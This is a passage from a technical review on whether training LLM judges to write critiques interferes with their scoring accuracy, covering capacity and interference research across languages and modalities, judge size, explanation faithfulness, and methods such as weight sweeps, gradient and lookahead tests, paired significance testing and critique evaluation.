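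Suppose one task supplies 90% of the training examples and has three features of sizes 1.0, 0.5 and 0.25, while another supplies 10% and has two features of sizes 1.0 and 0.5. Multiplying size by frequency gives utilities of 0.9, 0.45 and 0.225 for the common task, and 0.1 and 0.05 for the rare one. A layer with room for three features learns nothing about the rare task, however long it trains, but a layer with room for five learns all the features. Changing the mixture to 60% and 40% raises the utility of the rare task's main feature to 0.4, which is enough for the three-feature layer to learn it. In a judge, the loss weights would have the same role as the frequencies, so adjusting them could sometimes replace training a larger model.

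Size also affects what a network retains. In a small network, updates from the common task erase what the network has just learned about the rare one. A larger network can master the common task. The gradients from that task then become small, and progress on the rare task accumulates.

Huang and colleagues tested this on language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters, mixing small artificial tasks into ordinary text. Only the larger models learned the rarest tasks. The researchers also measured the cosine between the gradient from ordinary text and the direction that would improve an artificial task. It averaged 0.10 in a 20-million-parameter model, with a spread of 0.09, and almost exactly zero in a 1-billion-parameter model, with a spread of 0.02. The problem in the small model was that ordinary text kept pushing the task's weights about at random, not that it consistently opposed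 the task, since the average was positive. The cosines cover only selected neurons in the first layer.

The theory assumes that the tasks share no features. A judge's critique and score concern the same answer and should share many features, so a judge may need less extra capacity than the theory implies. But the theory doesn't cover objectives that require different changes to the same feature.

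### Interference between languages

The clearest older evidence comes from translation. In *Causes and Cures for Interference in Multilingual Translation*, Shaham, Elbayad and colleagues (2022) compared the test loss of models trained on one language pair with that of models trained on several, and reported the relative difference. If the single-pair model has a loss of 2.0 and the multilingual model has a loss of 2.1, the result is −5%, which counts as interference. A positive result counts as synergy.

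Researchers trained models to translate English into Spanish alongside other language pairs, with 15.2 million English-Spanish sentence pairs making up about a fifth of the data. Interference from the other languages was severe in models with 11 million and 44 million parameters and absent at 176 million. At about 704 million, training on the other languages clearly improved translation into Spanish.

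Interference depended on model size relative to the amount of data. The 176-million-parameter model went from synergy to interference at the same point as a model a quarter of its size with a quarter of the Spanish data. The larger model had about 12 parameters for each Spanish sentence pair, while the 7-billion-parameter judge that Wang and colleagues trained on about 164,000 comparisons had roughly 43,000 for each comparison. The two ratios are only crudely comparable, because comparisons are much longer than sentences and the judge's weights already hold what it learned in pretraining. Still, the difference makes a simple shortage of parameters an unlikely cause of interference in judges of this size.

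Larger models also needed the right mixture of data. The two larger translation models performed worse with a common setting that gives small languages extra weight than with milder settings.

Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, extended this line of work to general language models, with 774 training runs and models of up to 8 billion parameters. They fitted the loss for each language as

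L = L∞ + A · K^0.11 / N^α + B · K^−0.04 / D^β

where K is the number of languages, N the number of parameters and D the data for the language in question. The exponent 0.11 means that each added language takes up a little capacity, and −0.04 means that each language needs slightly less data of its own, because it learns from the others. Quadrupling the number of languages without harming any of them takes 1.4 times the parameters and 2.74 times the total data, or 32% less data per language. By the same formula, doubling the number takes only about 18% more parameters.

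A slightly larger model would make up for the effect of a critique objective if that objective harmed a judge no more than a second language does. But languages still interfered with one another at 2 billion parameters, even though they are all the same kind of task. In bilingual training, the average transfer score was −0.23 for languages that share a script and −0.39 for those that don't, where a negative score indicates interference. Shaham and colleagues had found that similarity between languages hardly mattered once there was plenty of data, so the two studies' findings conflict on how much interference depends on the choice of tasks.

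### When competition turns into synergy

Critiques and scores differ more than two languages do, so studies that mix text with speech or images may be a closer comparison. Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, ran more than 250 experiments on seven kinds of data, with models of 8 million to 30 billion parameters. They modelled the loss on an equal mixture of two kinds as

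joint loss = average of the two separate losses − C + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here C is the most that the two kinds of data can help each other, D is the total data, and the last two terms are the harm from competition. The mixture helps once C exceeds that harm, a point the researchers call the competition barrier.

In a hypothetical case, C is 0.05, the data penalty is 0.02, and the size penalty is 0.10 at 1 billion parameters and halves with every tenfold increase in size. The total penalty is then 0.12 at 1 billion parameters, 0.07 at 10 billion and 0.045 at 100 billion. Only the largest model's total is below C, so only that model benefits from the mixture. If the data penalty were 0.06, it would exceed C by itself, and no model would benefit.

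For speech and text, the fitted law predicted that crossing the barrier with the least compute would take 28.35 billion parameters and 45.12 billion tokens. Aghajanyan and colleagues then trained models with 350 million, 2.7 billion and 30 billion parameters, and the largest crossed the barrier as predicted. This result is impressive, but it covers only one pair of data types, and the formula guarantees a crossing at some scale whenever C is positive.

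A 2026 successor separates the part of the cost that size can remove from the part that it can't. Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures*, trained mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their weights, on text, images and audio. The models had between 457 million and 8.3 billion parameters. In the fitted law, adding other data changes both the effective size of the model and the effective amount of data for the kind being measured:

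effective data = D · e^(v · h)

where h is the share of the mixture taken up by the other data and v is its effect. With v = −1 and h = 0.5, the model learns as if it had 61% of its actual data. That loss of data is the same at every model size, whereas a penalty on effective size matters less and less as the model grows.

Images also interfered strongly with learning audio, while audio had a negligible effect on learning images or text. Training a judge to write critiques could likewise hurt its scoring even if training it to score doesn't hurt its critiques, so a developer has to measure both effects. The law predicted eight of nine losses to within 2.6% in three further runs, one of them with a 12.6-billion-parameter model. But the law assumes that data interference doesn't depend on model size, and the good fit supports this assumption without testing it separately.

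*Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* (Ma and Narayanan, 2026) points to a requirement that earlier studies had not isolated, a minimum number of training examples that contain both types of input. In part of one task, a network had to add a digit from an image to a digit from a recording and give the last digit of the sum, so neither input was useful alone. Adding more separate images and recordings never improved performance on this part. Adding examples with both inputs did, but only after the network had about 2,900 of them. Smaller checks with other architectures and sizes gave the same qualitative result.

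The comparison with judges is loose, because image and sound are both inputs here, while a critique and a score are both outputs. Still, it suggests that a developer hoping for synergy should collect critiques and preferences for the same answers before paying for a larger model.

### What extra parameters can't fix

Some conflicts between scoring and explanation come from the training data or the reward. Suppose annotators prefer the padded answer in 60% of comparisons, but padding is marked as a flaw in the reference critiques. A small judge might compromise between the two. A large one can learn separate features for what annotators prefer and what counts as a flaw in the critiques, and so lower both losses, but its critiques would then no longer explain its scores. Extra capacity can therefore remove the interference between the two tasks while making the critiques less faithful.

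Poor critiques can limit larger models too. A larger model trained on shuffled critiques has more room to memorize them but still learns nothing from them about which answer is better. Repeating a small set of good critiques may not help much either. Khandelwal and colleagues found that more than two passes over the same images or audio brought negligible benefits, although Yang and colleagues' image-editing judge did well after ten passes over its critiques.

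Outcome-only training does not score the critique, whatever the judge's size. A larger judge may start with better critiques, but their quality can then fall further. The comparison in *R-Align* is consistent with this concern. The 14-billion-parameter judge started with a lower rate of flawed critiques than the 8-billion-parameter judge on all three benchmarks. After outcome-only training, its rate was higher than the smaller judge's on HelpSteer3 and RewardBench 2, but not on PPE.

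Research on reinforcement learning for maths also suggests that larger models may not escape the trade-off. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) describes negative interference, in which learning to solve some problems makes a model less likely to solve others. This interference was more severe in Qwen2.5-Math-7B than in the 1.5-billion-parameter version. After training, the larger model could do worse than the smaller one when each had many attempts at a problem.

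Gradient conflict can persist in larger models. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) compares the gradients that two Llama models, the larger being Llama-3.1-8B, get from differently worded prompts. The conflict was about equally severe in both and was concentrated in the earliest layers. This result seems to differ from Huang and colleagues' because their artificial task had little to do with ordinary text, while different wordings of a prompt all act on the same features. A judge's two objectives probably overlap more than that task and ordinary text do, but less than different wordings of a prompt.

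### Judges of different sizes

The most relevant evidence on whether larger models escape the trade-off comes from Ankner and colleagues, who trained critique-writing judges and score-only models at two sizes. Writing critiques helped the 70-billion-parameter judge about a point more than the 8-billion-parameter judge on RewardBench, but about a point less when the judges picked the best of 16 answers. These results don't show a trend that can be extrapolated to larger models, because the two measures conflict and the study covers only two sizes, with two training seeds for each model.

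The penalty for training the score head on a teacher's critiques was also about half as large for the bigger judge. Greater capacity might explain this, but a simpler possible explanation is similarity to the teacher. The 70-billion-parameter judge probably writes more like the 405-billion-parameter teacher than the 8-billion-parameter judge does, so its own critiques would differ less from those its score head was trained on.

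Larger judges may be better at ignoring bad critiques. *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* tests reward models given critiques written by LLaMA2-7B-Chat, a weak model. On RewardBench's deliberately tricky chat questions, these critiques lowered the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter reward model from 64.3% to 49.3%, while a 35-billion-parameter model stayed at about 69%. The two models came from different developers, so size isn't the only difference.

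The reward for human reasons in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* raised average accuracy by 6.1 points for Qwen3-14B and 4.3 points for Qwen3-30B-A3B, removing 26% of the 14B model's errors and 22% of the 30B model's. Which model counts as larger is ambiguous, because the 30B model is a mixture of experts that uses only about 3 billion parameters for each token, while the 14B model uses all of its parameters. The gains also varied by subject with no clear pattern. On JudgeBench, the 14B judge gained 12.5 points in maths and 4.8 in coding, while the 30B judge gained nothing in maths and 19.0 in coding.

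In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) compared Qwen3 models of three sizes as judges, without training them for the task. Each model judged RewardBench both directly and after written reasoning, and saw every pair in both orders. The averages in the table weight the four categories equally.

| Accuracy (%) | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
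|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, direct verdict | 64.0 | 44.5 | 47.8 | 51.5 | 51.9 |
| 0.6B, reasoning first | 83.0 | 46.6 | 48.1 | 70.3 | 62.0 |
| 1.7B, direct verdict | 86.5 | 46.6 | 71.6 | 65.8 | 67.6 |
| 1.7B, reasoning first | 93.0 | 60.1 | 71.7 | 86.9 | 77.9 |
| 4B, direct verdict | 95.1 | 60.1 | 84.2 | 77.1 | 79.1 |
| 4B, reasoning first | 96.1 | 78.8 | 87.7 | 96.1 | 89.7 |

Reasoning added about 10 points at every size. Since larger models make fewer errors, the same gain removed a fifth of the errors at 0.6B, a third at 1.7B and half at 4B. As model size increased, the gain also shifted from easier to harder questions. On ordinary chat, the gain fell from 19 points at 0.6B to 1 point at 4B, where there was little left to improve. On Chat Hard, it rose from 2 points to 19.

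Jayarao and colleagues conclude that a judge needs a minimum capacity to be reliable. Even with reasoning, the 0.6B model scored below 50% on Chat Hard and safety, which is worse than always picking the first answer. A written safety rubric listing what makes a refusal good or bad also helped only the larger models. It lowered the 0.6B model's safety accuracy by 4 points but raised that of the 1.7B and 4B models by 13 and 11 points.

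This evidence concerns how well a model uses reasoning when it judges. It can't show whether learning to write critiques interferes less with scoring in larger models, because none of these models was trained as a judge on either task. To test that, a developer would have to train judges at several sizes, each with and without the critique objective.

### Whether explanations improve with size

Models with similar accuracy can give very different explanations. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* tested OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini, and found similar accuracy but almost 50% lower rationale consistency for o3-mini. In one example, the models compared two sets of adverts for a game called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. Both chose the answer that people preferred. o3 noted that the other answer broke the limit and never named the game, and its reasons matched three of the annotators'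 four points. o3-mini praised the winner's emoji and its heading, which said "Under 100 Characters", but didn't check the length and matched none of the four points.

Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash had a similar gap. These pairs suggest that bigger models agree more with human reasons, but the companies haven't published the models' sizes, and the models may also differ in training.

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues (2023) found that larger and more capable models produced less faithful reasoning on most of the tasks they studied. One of their tests treated reasoning as less faithful if the model gave the same answer without it. But a model that can work out 12 × 15 in a single pass will give the same answer either way, even if its written working accurately describes the calculation. The test therefore partly measures how much a model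 needs to write out its reasoning to reach the answer.

Among the Qwen3 judges, reasoning made far less difference to accuracy on ordinary chat at 4B than at 0.6B, so by this standard the larger judge's reasoning might look less faithful. On Chat Hard, the smaller judge's reasoning would look less faithful. Any comparison of faithfulness across sizes therefore has to use questions that are about equally hard for each model. Accuracy is also only a rough guide to how much reasoning changes verdicts, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out.

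Newer tests of whether models' explanations acknowledge what influenced them have had mixed results. When Hao and colleagues planted a plausible reason in models' reasoning, Qwen3-235B's explanations acknowledged the reason's influence about five times as often as Qwen3-8B's. But explanations from DeepSeek-R1, which is larger than either, acknowledged it only half as often as Qwen3-235B's. These models were answering questions, not judging answers, and gave their explanations after answering.

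Accuracy is therefore the only one of the three properties with good evidence of improving with size. Agreement with human reasons probably improves too, though outcome-only training can cancel the gain. The evidence on faithfulness is mixed, so a larger judge's critiques may not reveal more about its scores.

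## How to detect a trade-off in a particular judge

A developer can test a particular judge for a trade-off by training several versions that differ only in the weight on the critiques, then measuring each version's critique quality and scoring accuracy. Checking gradients during training takes less compute but is less reliable.

### Matched baselines and a weight sweep

The test needs three kinds of model, all built on the same backbone and trained on the same answers:

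1. A score-only model learns from the preference labels.
2. A critique-only model learns from the reference critiques.
3. Joint judges learn from both, at several critique weights.

If sharing the backbone does no harm, a joint judge will score at least as accurately as the score-only model and write critiques at least as good as those of the critique-only model. The main studies of joint training don't include a critique-only model.

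Matching compute is difficult because a critique adds hundreds of tokens to each example, so a joint judge uses far more compute than a score-only model on the same examples. Giving the score-only model equal compute means more passes over its labels, which can cause overfitting. The developer can train the score-only model once with the same number of passes and once with equal compute, and keep the better result.

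In *Critique-Guided Distillation for Robust Reasoning via Refinement*, Kapusuzoglu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) matched the number of updates instead, giving every method one pass over 100,000 examples. Training a model only to write a teacher's critiques lowered its score on an instruction-following test from 76.9% to 55.6%. A critique-only model damaged in this way would be a weak baseline and would make the joint judge look better than it should.

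Each kind of model also needs its own learning-rate search, because Xin and colleagues found that the learning rate affected results much more than the random seed did.

The closest published case is the image-editing judge that Yang and colleagues trained at five critique weights from 0 to 0.9. One training run took 40 to 50 GPU-hours, so training seven settings (the five joint weights and the two baselines) with five seeds each would take about 1,600 GPU-hours, or eight days on the eight GPUs they used. Trying three learning rates would triple that. Yang and colleagues did not evaluate the critiques at each weight, and they report no repeated training of the judge. They later trained the image editor with three seeds, and its gain on GEdit-Bench was stable at 0.95 ± 0.06, but this doesn't show how much the judge would vary between seeds.

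### Reading the curves

The developer can then plot accuracy against explanation quality, with a separate graph for usefulness, agreement with human reasons and faithfulness.

The results in this table are invented. Each cell gives accuracy, then the share of critiques that help a reader fix an answer, both as percentages averaged over five seeds.

| Critique weight | Synergy | Trade-off | Poor tuning |
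|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (score-only) | 80 / – | 80 / – | 80 / – |
| 0.3 | 82 / 58 | 80 / 51 | 77 / 50 |
| 0.5 | 83 / 63 | 78 / 56 | 73 / 48 |
| 0.7 | 82 / 65 | 75 / 60 | 76 / 55 |
| 1 (critique-only) | – / 60 | – / 62 | – / 60 |

In the synergy column, the joint judge at a weight of 0.5 beats both single-task models, but raising the weight to 0.7 increases usable critiques by two points and lowers accuracy by one. Joint training can therefore be better than separate training and still involve a trade-off between critique quality and accuracy when the weight changes.

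In the trade-off column, accuracy falls with every improvement in the critiques from 0.3 onwards, and no joint judge beats either baseline. Two separate networks would give 80 and 62, so the shortfall results from sharing one network.

In the poor-tuning column, the judge at 0.5 does worse on both measures than the judges at the values on either side. Competition between the objectives wouldn't cause that. More likely causes are an unsuitable learning rate, too many passes over the data, or a bad seed.

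A smooth curve can also come from poor tuning, for example if every joint judge used the learning rate that suited the score-only model. The developer should therefore retune the judges in the trade-off column before concluding that the trade-off is real. If their results move up towards 80 and 62, the original curve was below the Pareto front. With 35 runs to choose from, the best-looking points will also partly reflect luck, so it is safer to choose settings on validation data and plot their results on a separate test set.

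### Controls that separate the causes

If the joint judge beats the score-only model, the controls below can help explain why. Each keeps the answers and preference labels the same and changes the other information the model learns from.

Training a judge on critiques shuffled between answers tests whether any text would help, even if it describes a different answer. This made Yang and colleagues' judge much worse. Shuffling the critiques at scoring time tests whether a finished judge's scores depend on them. *MuseCritic* (2026), which trains a judge of songs, does this with five random shuffles. Using several is sensible because a single shuffle might happen to give songs the critiques of similar songs.

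Training the judge on neutral descriptions instead of critiques tests whether it benefits from learning to evaluate or only from learning to describe its input. The descriptions should be as long as the critiques.

Having a model write critiques without seeing the labels helps keep the labels from leaking into the text. For their main dataset, Yang and colleagues gave GPT-5 a grade from 1 to 4 for each edit and told it what to write for each grade. For visual quality, it was to describe perfect lighting and no artifacts for a 4, and one specific minor flaw for a 3. A judge could recover the grade from such text, and a grade carries more information than which of two edits won. For the label-blind version, they gave GPT-5 only the images and the editing instruction, and told it not to infer a score.

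The most important control, and the hardest to build, gives the score-only model the same help from the teacher as the jointly trained model. *Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (2026) has the nearest example, from imitation learning, where a model learns to copy an expert's actions. It replaces the language critiques with numerical rewards and keeps the rest of the pipeline, to test whether the language itself matters.

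For a judge, the teacher could turn each critique into grades for correctness, completeness and style, plus the position of the first error. The score-only model would learn to predict these numbers through extra output heads. If it then scored as accurately as the joint judge, the joint judge's advantage would have come from the teacher's knowledge rather than from learning to write critiques. A remaining gap would be harder to interpret, because a short list of numbers can't include everything in a critique.

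### Signals during training

The simplest signal is the cosine between the score gradient and the critique gradient, which the developer should measure layer by layer. But a gradient from a small batch is mostly noise, and noise pushes the cosine towards zero. Comparing two batches of the same task shows how much. The usual statistical correction for noisy measurements is then

corrected cosine = c_SC / √(c_SS · c_CC)

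where c_SC is the cosine between a score batch and a separate critique batch, c_SS is the cosine between two score batches, and c_CC is the cosine between two critique batches. With c_SC = −0.04, c_SS = 0.05 and c_CC = 0.20, the corrected cosine is −0.4. The measured angle is 92 degrees, which looks harmless, while the underlying angle is about 114. If c_SS is itself indistinguishable from zero, the batches are too small to say anything.

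How much the angle between the two gradients matters depends on the ratio of their lengths. If the weighted critique gradient is R times as long as the score gradient, a small step on their sum raises the preference loss whenever the cosine of the angle is below −1/R. That threshold is −0.5 at a ratio of 2 and −0.05 at a ratio of 20. Yang and colleagues plot only the length of the combined gradient, which can't show which objective dominates. That length starts larger at high critique weights and settles within the first epoch.

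A lookahead test measures the effect of a step directly. Fifty, Amid and colleagues (2021), in *Efficiently Identifying Task Groupings for Multi-Task Learning*, developed it to decide which tasks should share a network:

1. Save the shared weights and record the loss on task j.
2. Take one step on task i alone.
3. Measure the loss on task j again, using the same batch.
4. Restore the saved weights and continue training.

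The affinity of task i for task j is

Z = 1 − (loss on j after the step) / (loss on j before the step)

Z is the fractional drop in one loss after a training step on the other. If a step on the critique loss lowers the preference loss from 0.50 to 0.49, Z is +0.02. If a step on the preference loss raises the critique loss from 1.50 to 1.53, Z is −0.02. In this example, training on critiques helps scoring but training on preferences harms the critiques, which a single angle between the gradients can't show. The test also accounts for curvature and the actual learning rate. If the judge writes a critique before it scores, it has to write new critiques after the step, or the test will miss any effect of the changed text.

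Fifty and colleagues found that measuring the affinities between tasks at every tenth step led to task groups as good as those from measuring at every step. Measuring only during the first quarter of training gave worse results, because the affinities change over time. Early in training, nearly all the tasks seemed to help one another.

On nine attributes of celebrity faces, lookahead mostly picked good training partners, but for one attribute it picked the worst one. The affinities for that attribute were almost equal, so a small positive or negative value is not very reliable. Grouping tasks by gradient cosine did worse than lookahead on the faces and equally well on a set of indoor scenes. The best groups also changed when Fifty and colleagues doubled the learning rate or halved the batch size, so a lookahead result from a small pilot may not hold for the final judge.

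Newer methods try to predict the final result of joint training. Ayman, Mukhopadhyay and Laszka (2026), in *Ensemble Prediction of Task Affinity for Efficient Multi-Task Learning*, start with a gradient-based estimate of affinity. They then correct its errors with a second predictor, trained on a few task groups whose real gains they have measured. *Scalable Multitask Learning Using Gradient-based Estimation of Task Affinity* (2024) describes another method meant to avoid training every combination of tasks. These methods save little training when there are only two objectives. They would be more useful to a developer who split the critiques into accuracy, completeness, tone and safety, since those four objectives and the score can be combined in 31 ways.

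### What angles miss

*Multi-Task Learning for Metal Alloy Property Prediction* shows that the angle between tasks' gradients can fail to show whether joint training helps or hurts. All three pairs of tasks had average cosines within 0.002 of zero, yet joint training made two tasks worse and improved the third. Compared with separate networks, it lowered the explained variation in hardness from 83% to 69% and in resistivity from 90% to 84%, but raised the share of glass-forming alloys correctly identified from 62% to 72%.

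The paper's abstract mentions angles of 66 to 75 degrees, but those come from a calculation with idealized formulas. The measured angles were about 90 degrees. (An angle of 66 degrees would count as agreement anyway, because its cosine is positive.)

Noise may partly explain this puzzling result. Resistivity samples outnumbered hardness samples by 65 to 1, and the batch size was 32. If the batches were random draws from the pooled data, only about two in five contained any hardness samples, and most of those had just one. A gradient from one sample would look unrelated to almost any other gradient. The paper doesn't compare two batches of the same task, which would have revealed this noise.

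In a later experiment, PCGrad, which acts only on conflicting steps, raised the explained variation in hardness from 76% to 86%, while the result for resistivity got slightly worse. This suggests that an average near zero can hide conflicting steps. The paper treats the gain as proof of conflict, but PCGrad also changes the balance between the tasks, which may explain some of it.

### How large a difference has to be

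Small differences in accuracy easily arise by chance. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error of an accuracy p measured on n independent questions as √(p(1 − p)/n). For a judge that scores 90% on RewardBench's 2,985 pairs, the standard error is 0.55 percentage points. If two judges take independent tests of that size, the standard error of the difference between their scores is √2 times as large, so the difference must reach 1.5 points (1.96 standard errors) to be significant at the 5% level.

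Judges in a weight sweep score the same pairs, so a paired test can detect smaller differences between them. Pairs that both judges get right, or both get wrong, contribute nothing to the difference. If two judges differ on only 149 of the 2,985 pairs (5%), the standard error of the difference is about 0.41 points, and a gap of 0.8 points is significant. With a gap that size, one judge is right on about 87 of the 149 pairs and the other on about 62.

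Developers who don't have the individual verdicts can use a rule of thumb from *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) and take the standard error of one model's score as an estimate of the paired standard error of a difference. The two were about the same across many benchmarks. The table applies both methods.

| Benchmark and accuracy | Pairs | Standard error | Gap needed, independent tests | Gap needed, paired rule of thumb |
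|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, 90% | 2,985 | 0.55 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| JudgeBench, 64% | 350 | 2.6 | 7.1 | 5.0 |
| JudgeBench, both sets, 64% | 620 | 1.9 | 5.3 | 3.8 |

JudgeBench's main set has 350 pairs written by GPT-4o, and Tan and colleagues made another 270 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *BiasScope* (2026), a paper on biases in judge models, uses all 620. The five reward models that Tan and colleagues tested scored between 59.4% and 64.3% on the main set. These scores are too close to rank the models without a paired test.

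Results for single subjects are even weaker evidence. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* reports a 19-point gain in coding for its 30B judge, which amounts to eight of the 42 coding pairs.

These figures are somewhat optimistic for RewardBench. Its headline score averages the categories instead of pooling the pairs, so each of the 358 chat pairs counts about four times as much as a reasoning pair. For a judge that scores 90% in every category, this weighting raises the standard error from 0.55 to 0.63 percentage points. Lambert and colleagues list the 984 coding pairs as 164 problems, each in six programming languages, and a judge that misses a bug in Java may well miss it in Go. Miller found that allowing for this kind of overlap nearly doubled the standard error on a maths test that repeats its questions in different languages.

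A judge that samples its critiques can also give different verdicts on the same pair. According to *evalci* (2026), a software library for these calculations, one model's scores on two runs can differ by more than the published gap between two models. Averaging several judgments of each pair reduces this noise. In Miller's worked example, two samples per question lower the variance by a third and four lower it by half.

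Detecting a trade-off requires training with several seeds, however much each model is tested. A significant paired test shows that two particular networks differ, but the difference could come from the seed rather than the critique weight. On one benchmark, Wang found that models differing only in their training seed gave significant results more often than expected by chance. If accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, comparing two settings with five seeds each can detect a gap of about 1.2 points.

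*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) suggests two checks on the whole procedure. The first is a null test, a comparison where the true difference is zero. For judges, this could be done by splitting ten training runs of one recipe into two groups, which should come out equal. The second is a positive control, a comparison with a known effect. Judges trained on shuffled critiques would work for this.

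The same paper also fixes its equivalence bounds in advance, which matters when reporting that a judge has no trade-off, because a non-significant difference could just mean that the test was too small. If the developer decides beforehand that a one-point loss would be acceptable, an interval from −0.9 to +0.5 supports the claim, and one from −1.9 to +1.5 is inconclusive.

### Measuring the critiques

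Critique quality is harder to measure than verdict accuracy. Human raters can score the critiques, but *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* found that the critiques raters like best don't necessarily lead to better corrections. Raters should not know which judge wrote a critique. The developer should also remove the verdict, because raters may mark down critiques whose conclusion they dislike.

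Matching critiques to human reasons requires splitting the critiques into separate claims, and a language model that does the splitting may tidy them up. Li and colleagues guard against this in EnGRICH's evaluation. They give the model only the critique and withhold the human reasons, the right answer and the name of the judge. The model must keep vague praise, unsupported assertions and repetitions, and support every claim with an exact quotation. They also set no target number of claims, so padding in the critique remains in the extracted claims.

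To measure a critique's usefulness, the developer can have a fixed model revise each answer with the critique's help, then count how many revisions are correct. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) notes that this test alone lets vague or irrelevant critiques pass, because the reviser may have found the error unaided. It therefore adds a check that the critique is relevant and useful as guidance.

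Comparison groups also help. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) compares how a model continues a solution when given a critique, a generic hint or neither. If 40% of answers were correct after a plain retry, 48% after a hint to look for mistakes and 55% after the critique, only the last seven points would be due to what the critique says. The paper also uses a grader that has the reference answer to check every error a critique lists. This catches false accusations that a good reviser would ignore.

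Language-model graders are cheap enough for a full sweep, but they may reward fluency, which could make a trade-off appear where none exists. Judges with a higher critique weight are trained more on the teacher's style, so a grader that favors this style would give them higher marks even if they found no more errors. If accuracy fell slightly over the same range, the graph would show the same pattern as the trade-off column in the invented table.

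The developer can check whether a grader favors polish over correctness by mixing polished critiques that contain a false claim with clumsy ones that are correct. A grader that rates the polished ones higher is unusable. It also helps to choose a grader from a different model family than the teacher. Giving the grader a human critique for comparison helps too, and made Gemini 2.5 Pro much more accurate when Wang and colleagues checked it by hand.

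Measuring faithfulness requires the causal tests described earlier, such as swapping critiques or editing answers. *IRPM* (2026) uses a quicker check, in which GPT-5 reads 2,000 critiques and infers the score from each one alone. This reveals critiques that don't fit their scores, but a match doesn't show that the critique produced the score.

All the judges should write critiques of the same answers, including the ones they misjudge. Grading only the critiques behind correct verdicts would test a more accurate judge on harder cases, because it gets more of those cases right. The samples also need to be large. With 300 critiques per judge, of which about 60% are usable, two independent samples have to differ by nearly 8 points for the difference to be statistically significant. Lowering that threshold to 3 points takes about 2,000 critiques per judge, or fewer if the developer compares the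 judges answer by answer.
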